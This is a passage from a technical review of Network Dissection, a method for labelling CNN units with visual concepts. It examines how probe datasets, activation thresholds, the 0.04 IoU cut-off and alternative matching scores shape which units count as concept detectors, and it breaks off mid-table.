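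Scenes and textures are therefore at a disadvantage to outlined objects, though for textures the disadvantage is smaller than it looks. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2018) note in *Unified Perceptual Parsing for Scene Understanding* that texture images are mostly close views of part of an object, so the texture and the response of a unit that detects it often fill much of the frame.

A box can also raise a score. Suppose a bicycle covers 1,000 pixels of its 4,000-pixel box. If a unit with a coarse activation map is active on exactly the area of the box, its IoU is 0.25 with the outline and 1 with the box. Switching from outlines to boxes can therefore raise some units' scores and lower others.

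Even datasets that outline concepts can leave regions unlabelled. Xiao and colleagues point out that the materials in OpenSurfaces are only partly annotated, so several regions in an image may have no label. If annotators marked a wooden table but not the wooden floor beneath it, a unit that responds to wood scores lower for being active on the floor, because the scoring treats unlabelled areas as not wood.

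Some researchers discard the outlines on purpose. *Extracting Interpretable Concept-Based Decision Trees from CNNs* (2019) tags a Broden image with a concept if any of its pixels carry that concept. These tags suit the paper's aim of training a classifier for each concept, but they can't show whether a unit was active on a lamp or on the wall behind it.

### Merging and dropping words

Merging synonyms in Broden limits the number of unique detectors and also changes the scores. Suppose a unit is active on 10,000 pixels and overlaps with 450 of the 2,000 pixels labelled "potted plant" and 450 of the 2,000 labelled "plant". As separate labels, each gives an IoU of 450 / 11,550, or 0.039, which is too low for the unit to count as a detector. If the two labels are merged, the IoU is 900 / 13,100, or 0.069, and the unit counts as a detector.

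But merging too much lowers the IoU. If the entry also included 40,000 pixels of trees on which the unit is inactive, the IoU would fall to 0.017. Broden's blacklist of general synonyms helps avoid this, since a word such as "machine" could join cars to things that look nothing like them.

The unit labels that Ramaswamy and colleagues published for ADE20k and Pascal show how much depends on these decisions. Five units are labelled "plant" on ADE20k, and all five become "potted plant" on Pascal. The IoU rises from 0.082 to 0.194 for unit 9 and from 0.068 to 0.140 for unit 181. Ramaswamy and colleagues treat the two labels as similar, which seems sensible. But Pascal has both labels, and seven of the listed units are labelled "potted plant" there and three "plant". Those ten units add two to the number of unique detectors, and would add only one if Pascal had a single label for plants. ADE20k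 also has separate labels for "sea" and "water", with four units each.

Xiao and colleagues revised Broden's word list on a larger scale. They wanted to train a network to outline many kinds of concepts at once, but Broden had far more examples of some classes than of others. Their version, Broden+, has 57,095 images and fewer classes.

| Category | Classes in Broden | Classes in Broden+ | Main change |
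|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 365 | matched to the scene classes of Places |
| Object | 584 | 335 | at least 50 images and 50,000 pixels per class |
| Part | 234 | 152 | at least 20 images per class |
| Material | 32 | 26 | similar materials merged, at least 50 images per class |
| Texture | 47 | 47 | none |
| Colour | 11 | 0 | removed |

Xiao and colleagues merged some materials, such as stone with concrete and clear plastic with opaque plastic. They also merged similar objects and parts from the different source collections, and removed conceptually inconsistent ones by hand.

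*Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), a review of methods that find concepts inside networks, reports 1,002 classes for Broden+, but the classes in the table add up to 925. The difference of 77 equals the number of objects with labelled parts, which Xiao and colleagues list on a separate line. These are probably already among the 335 objects, in which case the review counts them twice.

A layer dissected with Broden+ could have at most 335 different object labels, compared with 584 for Broden, and no unit could be labelled a colour detector. The effect would be largest in early layers, because colour units make up most of the interpretable units in AlexNet's first layer. Requiring a minimum number of examples per concept can also shorten the list. *Extracting Interpretable Concept-Based Decision Trees from CNNs* drops every Broden concept with fewer than 1,000 examples, which leaves about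 200 of 1,189.

### Chest X-rays and mammograms

Broden has no labels for diseases, so dissecting a medical network requires other annotations, which only specialists can supply. In *Towards Semantic Interpretation of Thoracic Disease and COVID-19 Diagnosis Models*, Khakzar, Musatian and colleagues (2021) applied Network Dissection to networks trained on chest X-rays, using two annotated collections. NIH ChestX-ray8 has boxes for eight diseases or abnormalities, and a COVID-19 collection has outlines for 14 concepts, including the lungs and medical devices. Together they cover at most 22 concepts, compared with 1,197 in Broden.

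Khakzar and colleagues kept the 0.5% activation threshold and the 0.04 cut-off from 2017. A network trained in the usual way had 65 detectors, and one trained to give more weight to rare diagnoses had 100, though it classified X-rays no better. They conclude that the weighting made the network more interpretable. They acknowledge that the cut-off affects the number of detectors and say they are interested in the comparison between networks. With so few labels available, many of the 100 detectors must share one.

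Khakzar and colleagues also changed which images count towards the IoU. They sum only over images that contain the concept, whereas Bau and colleagues sum over all images that have a label of the same category. Suppose a disease covers 5,000 pixels, and a unit is active on 1,000 pixels in images with the disease, 500 of which lie on it. Under Khakzar and colleagues' rule, the IoU is 500 / 5,500, or 0.091. If the unit is also active on 9,000 pixels in images without the disease, the original rule would include them and the IoU would be 500 / 14,500, or 0.034. With a cut-off of 0.04, the unit would count as a detector only under the newer rule, so the same cut-off is not equally strict in both studies.

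This matters for cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. A box for it has to include the heart, so a unit that responds to every heart, healthy or not, could score well on the X-rays with the diagnosis without being penalized on the others. One of the networks was trained only to separate healthy from unhealthy X-rays, without the extra weighting. Most of its detectors were for cardiomegaly and the cardiomediastinum, the heart and the tissue around it. Khakzar and colleagues infer that cardiomegaly is an easy signal for a network to pick up. But some of these units may respond to the heart region in general, and the score doesn't separate them from units that respond to the diagnosis.

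The boxes are also loose. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) compares radiologists' annotations with a region that covers the lungs and heart plus a small margin. On average, 99.0% of an annotation's pixels fall inside this region for 827 outlines from CheXpert, another X-ray collection, but only 96.3% do for 188 NIH boxes, because some boxes extend over the chest wall. The area outside the region is small, but it doesn't include the healthy lung that a box may cover around a diseased spot.

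Other researchers replaced the fixed vocabulary with descriptions from specialists. In *Expert identification of visual primitives used by CNNs during mammogram classification*, Wu, Peck and colleagues (2018) took four networks trained to find cancer in mammograms and used Network Dissection only to show the image patches on which each unit was most active. Two radiologists and a medical physicist then described the patches. Of the 134 units the group compared with BI-RADS, the standard vocabulary for reporting mammograms, many matched its terms. Some units had no clear connection with breast cancer, and others mixed two things, such as masses and calcifications. One unit responded to the pectoralis muscle, for which the group gives no BI-RADS category. The outlines in their dataset mark only lesions, so automatic labelling with those outlines could not have identified the muscle as the unit's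 concept.

*DeepMiner*, a follow-up study by Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2018), used a ResNet-152 whose last convolutional layer has 2,048 units. Labelling them all by hand was not feasible, so the researchers chose the 20 units that most often influenced the network's decision for each of three classes (normal, benign and malignant). A radiologist and a medical physicist looked at these 60 units, and at least one of the two experts recognised a medical phenomenon in 45. Some of their descriptions are much more specific than "lesion", such as "edge of a mass with circumscribed margins" or "benign vascular calcifications".

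The count of 45 out of 60 can't be compared with a count from Network Dissection, because the units were the most influential ones, one expert's description was enough to count a unit, and nobody measured how well the descriptions fit images on which a unit was less active. Experts can name concepts that the dataset lacks, but they can't label every unit of every network.

*Mammo-CLIP Dissect* (2025) labels units automatically, using mammography concepts and a model that matches images with text. In a network trained on mammograms, mammography concepts dominated the labels. In a network trained on other images, the middle layers still received mostly mammography-related labels, while the last layer received a mixture. A network not trained on mammograms is unlikely to have units devoted to them, so some of these labels probably come from the choice of concepts and images.

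## How do the two cut-offs decide which units pass?

A unit can fail even when the dataset has suitable photographs and a label for the concept it responds to. The activation threshold and the IoU cut-off determine how common or rare a concept can be for any unit to detect it, and how much of a unit's response must fall on the concept. Network Dissection sets the activation threshold at the top 0.5% of positions and the IoU cut-off at 0.04.

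### Concepts that no unit can detect

Let $q$ be the share of pixels on which a unit is active, and $p$ the share of pixels that carry a concept. In these terms, the bound that applied to the dog unit on Pascal and ADE20k is

$$\mathrm{IoU} \le \frac{\min(q,p)}{\max(q,p)}$$

A unit reaches it only if the smaller area lies completely inside the larger one. For the ceiling to exceed a cut-off $c$, the concept's share has to satisfy

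$$c\,q < p < \frac{q}{c}$$

With $q = 0.005$ and $c = 0.04$, a unit can pass for a concept only if the concept covers between 0.02% and 12.5% of the pixels. If sky covers 15%, a unit that is active only on sky has an IoU of 0.005 / 0.15, or 0.033, and doesn't count as a sky detector. If door handles cover 0.01%, a unit that is active on all of them has an IoU of at most 0.02, because its active area is fifty times as large as the area of the door handles.

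A larger active share moves the band upwards:

| Share of pixels on which the unit is active | Rarest detectable concept | Most common detectable concept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.02% of pixels | 12.5% of pixels |
| 1% | 0.04% | 25% |
| 5% | 0.2% | no limit |

With an active share of 5%, the formula gives an upper limit of 125%, so no concept is too common to detect. But a concept that covers 0.1% of the pixels is too rare to detect, although a unit can detect it with an active share of 0.5% or 1%.

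A unit's active share and a concept's share of the area are both measured only on the images labelled for the concept's category, where the active share can be far from 0.5%. There are 47 texture classes and each label covers a whole image, so the average texture covers about 2.1% of the area of the texture images. A unit that is active on 0.05% of that area can only detect concepts that cover less than 1.25%, so it can't get an average texture as its label, however well it responds to one. For a unit that is active on 4% of the area, there is practically no upper limit on concept size. The range of concept sizes that a unit can detect therefore differs between units in the same layer.

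Colours are close to the upper limit for most units. Broden has a colour name for every pixel of nearly every image, so the active share for colours is close to 0.5%. Each of the eleven names covers 9.1% of the pixels on average, so the highest possible score for an average colour is 0.055, just above the cut-off. Colours are unlikely to be equally common in photographs, so one or two of them may well cover more than 12.5% of the pixels, and no unit with an active share of 0.5% could count as a detector for those colours.

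The ceiling can also change a unit's label. Suppose grey covers 20% of the pixels and a unit is active only on grey. Its IoU with "grey" is 0.025. If roads cover 1% of the pixels and 15% of the unit's active area lies on roads, its IoU with "road" is 0.053. Network Dissection would count the unit as a road detector. This may partly explain why raters accepted its labels for only 44% of the colour units in AlexNet's first layer.

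### The overlap that 0.04 requires

To judge whether 0.04 is strict, one needs to know what a unit would score by chance. If a unit's active pixels have no relation to the concept, a share $p$ of them will lie on it anyway. The overlap is then $qp$, and

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{\text{chance}} = \frac{qp}{q + p - qp}$$

The expected chance score increases with $p$ but never exceeds the active share $q$. When $q$ is 0.5%, it is at most 0.005, so a cut-off of 0.04 is at least eight times the chance level for every concept.

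One can also work out how much of a unit's response has to lie on the concept for the unit to pass. Let $f$ be the share of the unit's active area that does. The overlap is $fq$, the union is $q + p - fq$, and the IoU exceeds $c$ when

$$f > \frac{c\,(q+p)}{q\,(1+c)}$$

The table gives the results for an active share of 0.5% and a cut-off of 0.04. The last column, $fq/p$, is the share of the concept's area on which the unit has to be active.

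| Concept's share of pixels | Highest possible IoU | IoU by chance | Share of the unit's active area that must lie on the concept | Share of the concept's area that the unit must cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.04 | 0.0002 | 4% | 100% |
| 0.05% | 0.10 | 0.0005 | 4.2% | 42% |
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 0.0025 | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.0046 | 42% | 4.2% |
| 12.5% | 0.04 | 0.0048 | 100% | 4% |

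To count as a detector for a concept that covers 5% of the pixels, a unit needs 42% of its active area to lie on the concept. For a concept that covers 0.5%, it needs only about 8%. By this measure, the 0.04 cut-off is much stricter for common concepts than for rare ones.

Relative to chance, the requirement is stricter for the rarer concept. A unit unrelated to either concept would have 5% of its active area on the common one and 0.5% on the rarer one. To pass, a unit therefore needs about 8 times the chance overlap for the common concept and about 15 times for the rarer one. The comparison with chance might matter to a researcher who wants to know whether a unit has anything to do with a concept, but someone who reads "lamp" as a description of what the unit responds to should care about the raw overlap.

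Units that pass the same cut-off for different concepts may match them very differently. For a concept that covers 5% of the pixels, an IoU of 0.09 is close to the highest possible score and means that 91% of the unit's active area lies on the concept. For a concept that covers 0.5%, the same IoU means that only 17% does. In a layer with 40 object detectors and 5 colour detectors, the colour detectors probably passed a harder test.

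### Whether 0.04 is too low

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, calls the IoU cut-off of 0.04 "surprisingly low" and notes that it comes without an explanation. He adds that even the best units in the published examples have an IoU of only about 30%. He also objects that only a small fraction of the units in ResNet, the most interpretable of the networks, exceed the cut-off, that only about a quarter of the concepts in the dataset match any unit, and that up to 37 units share the label "airplane". He considers this weak evidence that networks store human concepts in single units.

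In their longer account of the method, Zhou and colleagues give the 0.04 cut-off in brackets and do not derive it. The chance level partly justifies it after the fact, because a unit active on random pixels should score far below 0.04. But this would justify 0.02 just as well, and it doesn't show that a unit above the cut-off is a good detector.

His reading of the scores is less convincing. He describes the test as highlighting the same regions "in 4% of cases", but an IoU of 0.04 can mean that anywhere from 4% to all of the unit's active area lies on the concept, depending on how common the concept is. His description roughly fits rare concepts but greatly understates the overlap for common ones. His 30% figure has the same problem. If airplanes covered 1.5% of the pixels, the highest possible IoU would be 0.33, and a unit with a score of 0.30 would be nearly as good an airplane detector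 as the activation threshold allows.

The remark about the small fraction of units also conflicts with the published counts. In the short 2017 paper by Zhou, Bau and Torralba, 858 of the 2,048 units (42%) in the last convolutional layer of the ImageNet-trained ResNet detect an object. The remark does fit the ratio of unique detectors to units, since those 858 units detect only 75 different objects.

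Freiesleben raises another objection that changing the cut-offs cannot resolve. By his definition, a unit represents a concept only if the unit responds to the concept and removing the unit also removes the concept's role in the network's predictions. IoU measures only the first condition.

### A larger or smaller active share

Many later studies kept both cut-offs from 2017. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) uses the top 0.5% and an IoU above 0.04. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) still uses 0.04, although it scores learned directions, which combine many units, instead of single units. With 512 directions in a ResNet18, it reports 407 detectors for 269 different concepts: 165 scenes, 66 objects, 22 textures, 11 parts, 4 materials and 1 colour. If these directions are active on about as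 few pixels as units are in the 2017 method, it is not surprising that only one concept is a colour, since colours are close to the ceiling.

In *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019) used Network Dissection to study adversarial examples, images with small changes designed to make a classifier fail. They describe a unit's mask as the top 5% of its activations, ten times the original share, and keep the cut-off of 0.04. Since they present this as a summary of the 2017 method, the 5% may be a slip for 0.5%.

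If it isn't a slip, it has a large effect on what a detector is. The chance IoU for very common concepts approaches the active share $q$, so a unit that is active on random pixels can pass the test as soon as $q$ is larger than the cut-off. It does so for every concept with

$$p > \frac{c\,q}{q - c + c\,q}$$

With an active share of 5% and an IoU cut-off of 0.04, a unit that is active on random pixels would be expected to pass for any concept that covers more than about 17% of pixels, such as a very common colour. With an active share of 0.5% or 1%, such a unit could pass only by a sampling accident. Researchers who raise the active share therefore need to raise the IoU cut-off as well.

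Xu and colleagues' main test doesn't depend on the cut-off. They ranked the units of a ResNet-152 by how much the adversarial changes altered their masks, then compared the IoU of the 10 to 100 most sensitive units in a layer with that of random sets of the same size. In most cases the sensitive units had significantly higher IoU ($p < 0.05$).

For this test, they averaged each unit's IoU scores over all concepts, which avoids the cut-off but can favour units that respond a little to everything. A unit that matches one of Broden's 1,197 concepts perfectly and overlaps with none of the others would average 0.0008. If the typical concept covers 0.1% of the pixels, a unit that is active on a random 5% of them would average about 0.001. Real units overlap with many concepts at once, so the comparison is rarely this extreme.

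La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) varied the active share in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*. They labelled 100 random units with formulas of up to three concepts, using the top 0.5%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the units' activations in turn. As the share increased, colours became more frequent among the labels and objects less frequent.

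The ceiling predicts such a shift even if the unit's behaviour stays the same. For a colour that covers 9.1% of the pixels, the highest possible IoU is 0.055 when the unit is active on 0.5% of the pixels and 0.91 when it is active on 10%. For an object that covers 0.5% of the pixels, the same change lowers the highest possible IoU from 1 to 0.05.

La Rosa and colleagues conclude that the size of the mask can't be the full explanation. They argue that a lower threshold enlarges the overlap with small concepts as well as large ones, and that colours and objects change in opposite directions despite having similar average areas. The argument from average areas is weak if the average covers only the images in which a concept appears. The average colour appears in about 94% of Broden's images and the average object in fewer than 1%, so colours cover a much larger share of all pixels even when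 the two take up the same area within an image.

They also formed masks of the same sizes from the lowest activations instead of the highest, and the mix of labels was different. Mask size does not easily explain this difference, because the ceiling depends only on size and would be the same for both. Their explanation is that units respond to different concepts at different levels of activation. Changing the active share probably changes the mix of labels through both mask size and activation level.

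This affects any comparison between layers or networks that detect different kinds of concept. A count at 0.5% disadvantages early layers, which have many colour and texture detectors, and the AlexNets trained on unlabelled data. The disadvantage would be smaller at 5%.

### A higher or lower IoU cut-off

The count is very sensitive to the IoU cut-off because many units score close to it. La Rosa and colleagues report the average IoU of Network Dissection's labels, with ADE20k as the probe dataset. For all but the first network, they used 50 random units.

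| Network | Trained on | Average IoU | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Places365 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| DenseNet161 | Places365 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| AlexNet | Places365 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| ResNet18 | ImageNet | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| VGG-16 | ImageNet | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Every average is within 0.01 of the cut-off, so a small change in the cut-off can change which units pass. In the unit labels published by Ramaswamy and colleagues, 123 units in a ResNet18 passed 0.04 on both ADE20k and Pascal, but only 45 of them would have passed 0.06.

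Bau and colleagues state in a single sentence of their method section that other cut-offs leave the ranking of the networks unchanged, but they give no counts at other cut-offs there. The claim allows later researchers to use 0.04 without defending it. Khakzar and colleagues rely on the same idea when they compare their X-ray networks and report, for instance, that pretraining on CheXpert increased the number and variety of detectors.

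A stable ranking is plausible for networks as far apart as AlexNet and ResNet. As a rough illustration, if the scores in the table followed a normal distribution, the share of units above each cut-off would be as follows.

| IoU cut-off | ResNet18 (Places365) | AlexNet (Places365) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 84% | 69% | 1.2 |
| 0.04 | 63% | 31% | 2.0 |
| 0.08 | 16% | 0.6% | 26 |

ResNet18 is ahead in every row, but its lead grows from 1.2-fold to 26-fold. Real scores can't be negative and probably have a longer tail at the top, so the exact figures mean little. Still, we can't infer the size of the differences from a stable ranking. A claim that one network is "twice as interpretable" as another holds only at the cut-off used.

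Changing the IoU cut-off can also change which network has more detectors. Suppose that network A has ten units with an IoU of 0.05 each, and that network B has four units with 0.15 and six with 0.01. At a cut-off of 0.04, A has ten detectors and B has four. At 0.06, A has none and B still has four. The order can reverse like this when one network has many mediocre matches and the other has a few good ones.

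Zhou and colleagues compared the object classes within a ResNet-152 and found almost no correlation ($r = 0.08$, which they describe as weakly positive) between the number of detectors for a class and the average IoU of those detectors. So the classes with the most detectors at an IoU cut-off of 0.04 may not be the ones with the most at 0.10. This result covers only classes within one network, so it doesn't show that raising the cut-off would change the ranking of networks.

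A fair test of the 2017 claim would count detectors and unique detectors for every network at several IoU cut-offs, from perhaps 0.02 to 0.2. It would need to include networks with similar counts, since nobody would expect AlexNet to overtake ResNet. It would also need to vary the active share, because the claim covers only the IoU cut-off and changing the active share favours some kinds of concept over others.

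Ranking networks by these counts would also need several training runs of each network, to show how much the counts vary by chance. Zhou and colleagues trained three further AlexNets from different random starting weights and found similar numbers of detectors and unique detectors, which is a good start. If the counts for two networks differ by less than the counts for two runs of the same network, they shouldn't be used to rank the networks.

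### Counting at every cut-off

One can avoid choosing an IoU cut-off by counting the detectors at every cut-off from 0 to 1 and plotting the counts as a curve. The curve starts at the total number of units with any overlap and falls to zero. The area under the curve summarises the layer in one number.

That area has a simple meaning. A unit whose best IoU is $s_k$ counts as a detector at every cut-off below $s_k$ and at none above it, so it adds exactly $s_k$ to the area. Over all units $k$ in the layer,

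$$\int_0^1 D(c)\,dc = \sum_k s_k$$

where $D(c)$ is the number of detectors at cut-off $c$. Divided by the number of units, the area is the average best IoU, which is the figure that La Rosa and colleagues report for their networks. In the example above, network A has an area of 0.5 and network B has 0.66, so B is ahead even though A has more detectors at 0.04.

The same works for unique detectors. A concept counts if at least one unit with that label is above the cut-off, so each concept adds the score of its best unit. Ten "dog" units then add no more than the best of them, which removes some of the advantage of very wide layers.

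The area doesn't depend on the IoU cut-off, but it does depend on the activation threshold and the highest possible IoU. A network whose units respond to concepts that cover about 0.5% of the pixels can have a larger area than one whose units respond equally well to concepts that cover 5%, because the highest possible IoU is 1 for the first and 0.10 for the second. The area also doesn't show where two curves cross. The full curves are more useful for comparing two networks, and they take up little more space.

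### Activations below the top 0.5%

Network Dissection labels each unit using only the top 0.5% of its activations. If the network also uses some of the lower activations, the label describes only part of what the unit does, and a layer could seem uninterpretable at its highest activations but interpretable at lower ones, or the reverse.

La Rosa and colleagues divide each unit's activations into ranges and label every range separately:

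1. They collect all the unit's non-zero activations over the probe dataset.
2. They sort the values into five groups with k-means, an algorithm that puts each value in the group whose average is closest to it. The lowest and highest value in a group become the limits of a range.
3. For each range, they form a mask of the pixels where the unit's activation lies within the limits.
4. They search for the formula of up to three concepts that has the highest IoU with this mask.

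They chose k-means over fixed percentiles because a percentile can split the responses to one concept, such as cars, between two ranges, so that neither range overlaps well with the concept. They chose five groups because using ten or fifteen mostly repeated the same labels with slightly lower scores, and fewer than about 30% of the labels were new. The fifth range covers the highest activations, including the top 0.5% and some below it.

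To see whether the network uses the lower ranges, they masked the activations in one range at a time and recorded how often the network's prediction changed. The table gives these results and the labels' average IoU for a ResNet18 trained on Places365. The last two columns give the share of 128 random units whose label in that range is a "default" label.

| Range | Average IoU | Predictions changed by masking | Default labels, ResNet18 | Default labels, DenseNet161 |
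|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 9.7% | 93% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 12.9% | 37% | 60% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 12.3% | 1% | 95% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 11.6% | 0% | 30% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 13.8% | 0% | 5% |

Masking the top 0.5% instead changed 12.9% of the predictions, about the same as masking range 2, 3 or 4. La Rosa and colleagues conclude that the full spectrum of activations affects the network's decisions. But the ranges are unlikely to contain equal numbers of positions. If the top 0.5% is by far the smallest set, the strongest activations matter more per position than the rest. The test also measures only the effect of removing activations, not whether the labels for a range are correct.

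The default labels are combinations of colours, such as "black or blue or grey", or of colours and something widespread, such as "black or blue or sky". La Rosa and colleagues noticed that the same few labels kept coming up for different units. They ran the method on untrained networks, whose activations are random with respect to the concepts, and found this kind of label in all five ranges. They call a range with such a label unspecialised, meaning that the unit either doesn't recognise anything specific there or ignores the concepts in the label.

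The chance formula predicts labels like these. If a mask is unrelated to any concept, its expected IoU with a concept increases with that concept's share of the pixels, so the best formula is the one that covers the most area. Joining colours with "or" is the easiest way to cover a large area with three words. If a mask covers a random third of the pixels and a formula covers half, their expected IoU is 0.25, close to the average of 0.27 for the lowest range. That range has the highest average IoU of the five and the least informative labels.

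A cut-off of 0.04 would therefore be useless for the lower ranges, because nearly all of the default labels would pass. Counting detectors there requires a cut-off that depends on mask size, a comparison with an untrained network, or a score that subtracts the overlap expected by chance. La Rosa and colleagues list one such score in their appendix.

The default labels are concentrated in the lowest two activation ranges in ResNet18 and in the middle range in DenseNet161. This is because the ResNet18 layer ends with a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, so its lowest activations are those closest to zero. The DenseNet161 layer has no ReLU, so its activations can be strongly negative and those near zero fall in the middle range. In both networks, then, activations close to zero carry little information about concepts.

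In networks with a ReLU, La Rosa and colleagues found that higher activation ranges tended to have more specific labels. Unit 455, for example, responds to streets in all its ranges, but the settings become more specific as the activation increases. Lower activations also tend to lie around the object that produces the higher ones, so a threshold that is slightly too low may label a unit with an object's surroundings instead of the object.

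Other units respond to unrelated things at different activation levels, as unit 368 does to windmills, closets and amusement parks. La Rosa and colleagues examined all five activation ranges of 128 units and judged about 85% of the units polysemantic. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* reports 31% for the highest activations alone. Some of this increase arises because a unit now counts as polysemantic if any one of its five labels is unrelated to the others. La Rosa and colleagues also acknowledge that the judgement is subjective. Even so, a count based on the top 0.5% probably includes many units that respond to other things at lower levels.

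## Which matching scores can tell the right concept from one too broad or too narrow?

Network Dissection labels each unit with the concept that has the highest IoU, but other scores can give the same unit a different label on the same images. For example, the made-up unit that is active only on grey pixels gets the label "road" because grey is too common for a high IoU. The correlation between its mask and the annotators' mask is 0.14 for "grey" and 0.10 for "road", so a researcher who used correlation would label it "grey".

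### One framework for many scores

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng point out that one can compute almost every score in use from two vectors, each with one number per input. The activation vector records how strongly the unit responds to each input. The concept vector is usually 1 for inputs that contain the concept and 0 for those that don't. They call this framework NeuronEval and use it to compare 18 scores.

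An input can be a whole image, a single pixel or a word in a text. In Network Dissection the inputs are pixels, and the concept vector comes from annotators' outlines. Other researchers get the concept vector from paid raters, another network, or generated images that show the concept.

Some scores first divide the inputs into those on which the unit is active and those on which it isn't. Let $b$ be the number of inputs where the unit is active and the concept is present, $u$ the number where only the unit is active, and $v$ the number where only the concept is present. Then

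$$\text{recall} = \frac{b}{b+u} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{b}{b+v}$$

$$\text{F1} = \frac{2b}{2b+u+v} \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{b}{b+u+v}$$

Recall is the share of the unit's active inputs that contain the concept, and precision is the share of the concept's inputs on which the unit is active. Many researchers swap the two names because they treat the unit as a classifier for the concept, rather than the concept as a prediction of the unit's activity.

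F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision. It equals $2\,\text{IoU}/(1+\text{IoU})$, so it ranks labels in the same order as IoU. An IoU cut-off of 0.04 is the same as an F1 cut-off of 0.077.

Other scores use the activations as they are, without a threshold. The mean activation difference (MAD) is the unit's average activation on inputs with the concept minus its average on inputs without it. AUC is the probability that a random input with the concept activates the unit more strongly than a random input without it, with ties counted as half. Correlation is the usual Pearson coefficient between the two lists:

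$$r = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(c_i - \bar c)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_c}$$

Here $a_i$ is the unit's activation on input $i$, $c_i$ is the concept's value for that input, bars mark averages, and sigmas are standard deviations.

Network Dissection, *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, and La Rosa and colleagues' work on activation ranges use IoU as the score. In 2023, Bills and colleagues used correlation to score explanations of units in a language model, and Huang and colleagues used F1 for the same purpose.

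Most studies with human raters measure something close to recall, because the raters see only images that strongly activate the unit. In the 2017 test of Network Dissection's labels, for example, raters could not notice that a label also fitted many images on which the unit was inactive.

### The "pets" unit

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the difference between the scores with six images that show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A unit is active only on the first three, so the right label is "pet". The table gives the unit's scores for four labels. The F1 and correlation columns follow from the definitions above.

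| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU | F1 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 | undefined |

Recall is perfect for both "pet" and "animal", so it can't rule out a label that is too broad. Precision is perfect for "dog", "cat" and "pet", so it can't rule out a label that is too narrow. IoU and F1 are perfect only for "pet". Correlation is undefined for "animal" because every image contains an animal, so the concept vector doesn't vary. The correlation would be defined and below 1 if the set included a few pictures of cars or houses.

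The choice of matching score also affects the number of unique detectors. Suppose a layer has three units that respond equally to all pets. With IoU, all three get the label "pet" and add one unique detector. With precision, "dog", "cat" and "pet" are tied, so small differences between the units could decide the labels, and the three units could add three unique detectors.

### Measures that disagree about the same units

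Real units show the same kind of disagreement. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) compared several measures of selectivity, meaning how specifically a unit responds to one class of image, in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*. They ran AlexNet on about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. They analysed 233 units in its last convolutional layer and about 5,000 in the two layers after it.

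One measure takes the 60 images that activate a unit most strongly and finds the largest share that belongs to a single class. Gale and colleagues call it precision, but it is a form of recall as this report uses the terms. Zhou and colleagues had used a version with human raters in 2015 and called a unit an object detector if the share was above 75%.

Another measure, class-conditional mean activity selectivity (CCMAS), compares the average activation on one class, $\mu_A$, with the average on all other images, $\mu_{\neg A}$:

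$$\text{CCMAS} = \frac{\mu_A - \mu_{\neg A}}{\mu_A + \mu_{\neg A}}$$

The group also used measures from signal detection. They looked for the activation threshold that best separated a class from the others, then recorded the hit rate (the share of the class above the threshold) and the false-alarm rate (the share of all other images above it).

The measures gave different estimates for the same units, and Gale and colleagues conclude that the top-60 measure and CCMAS give misleadingly high estimates. Even the most selective units had a poor hit rate, a high false-alarm rate, or both.

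Two made-up cases show how a unit can score high for a concept it matches poorly. With 721,536 images in 1,000 classes, an average class has about 720 images. If 50 of a unit's top 60 images show lamps, it scores 0.83 on the top-60 measure, even if it responds weakly to the other 670 or so lamp images. For CCMAS, suppose a unit has an activation of 1 on every lamp image, 10 on 1% of the other images, and 0 on the rest. Its average activation is 1 on lamp images and 0.1 on the others, which gives a CCMAS of 0.82, but about 7,200 images without a lamp activate it ten times as strongly as any lamp image does.

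Gale and colleagues also examined some units in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet that Network Dissection had labelled as object detectors, and again found low hit rates and high false-alarm rates. This is consistent with the 0.04 cut-off, which a unit can pass with only about 8% of its active area on the concept.

They conclude that networks of this kind do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers. That conclusion may be too strong for AlexNet, because they tested its units against ImageNet's classes. A unit that responds to every wheel would have many false alarms for "sports car" or any other single class of vehicle, but would still be a good wheel detector.

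### Deleting labels and adding labels

Gale and colleagues prefer the signal-detection measures, but their comparison has no way to test the measures themselves. Oikarinen and colleagues propose two sanity checks that do. In each, they start with a unit and its right concept, change the concept vector, and see whether the score falls.

- In the missing labels test, they turn each 1 in the concept vector into a 0 with a probability of one half. This imitates a label that is too narrow, such as "black cat" for a unit that responds to all cats.
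- In the extra labels test, they turn randomly chosen 0s into 1s until the concept has twice as many labels. This imitates a label that is too broad, such as "animal" for a unit that responds only to dogs.

They rescale every score to run from 0 to 1 and count only falls larger than 0.001. They run the tests on real units in eight settings, covering output and hidden units of image classifiers, units trained to recognise attributes of birds, and output units of the language model GPT-2. They also simulate ideal units that are active exactly where the concept is present. A score passes if it falls for more than 90% of units in both tests, for both real and simulated units.

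The table gives the share of real units for which the score fell, averaged over the eight settings.

| Score | Half the labels deleted | Labels doubled | Passes both tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | no |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | no |
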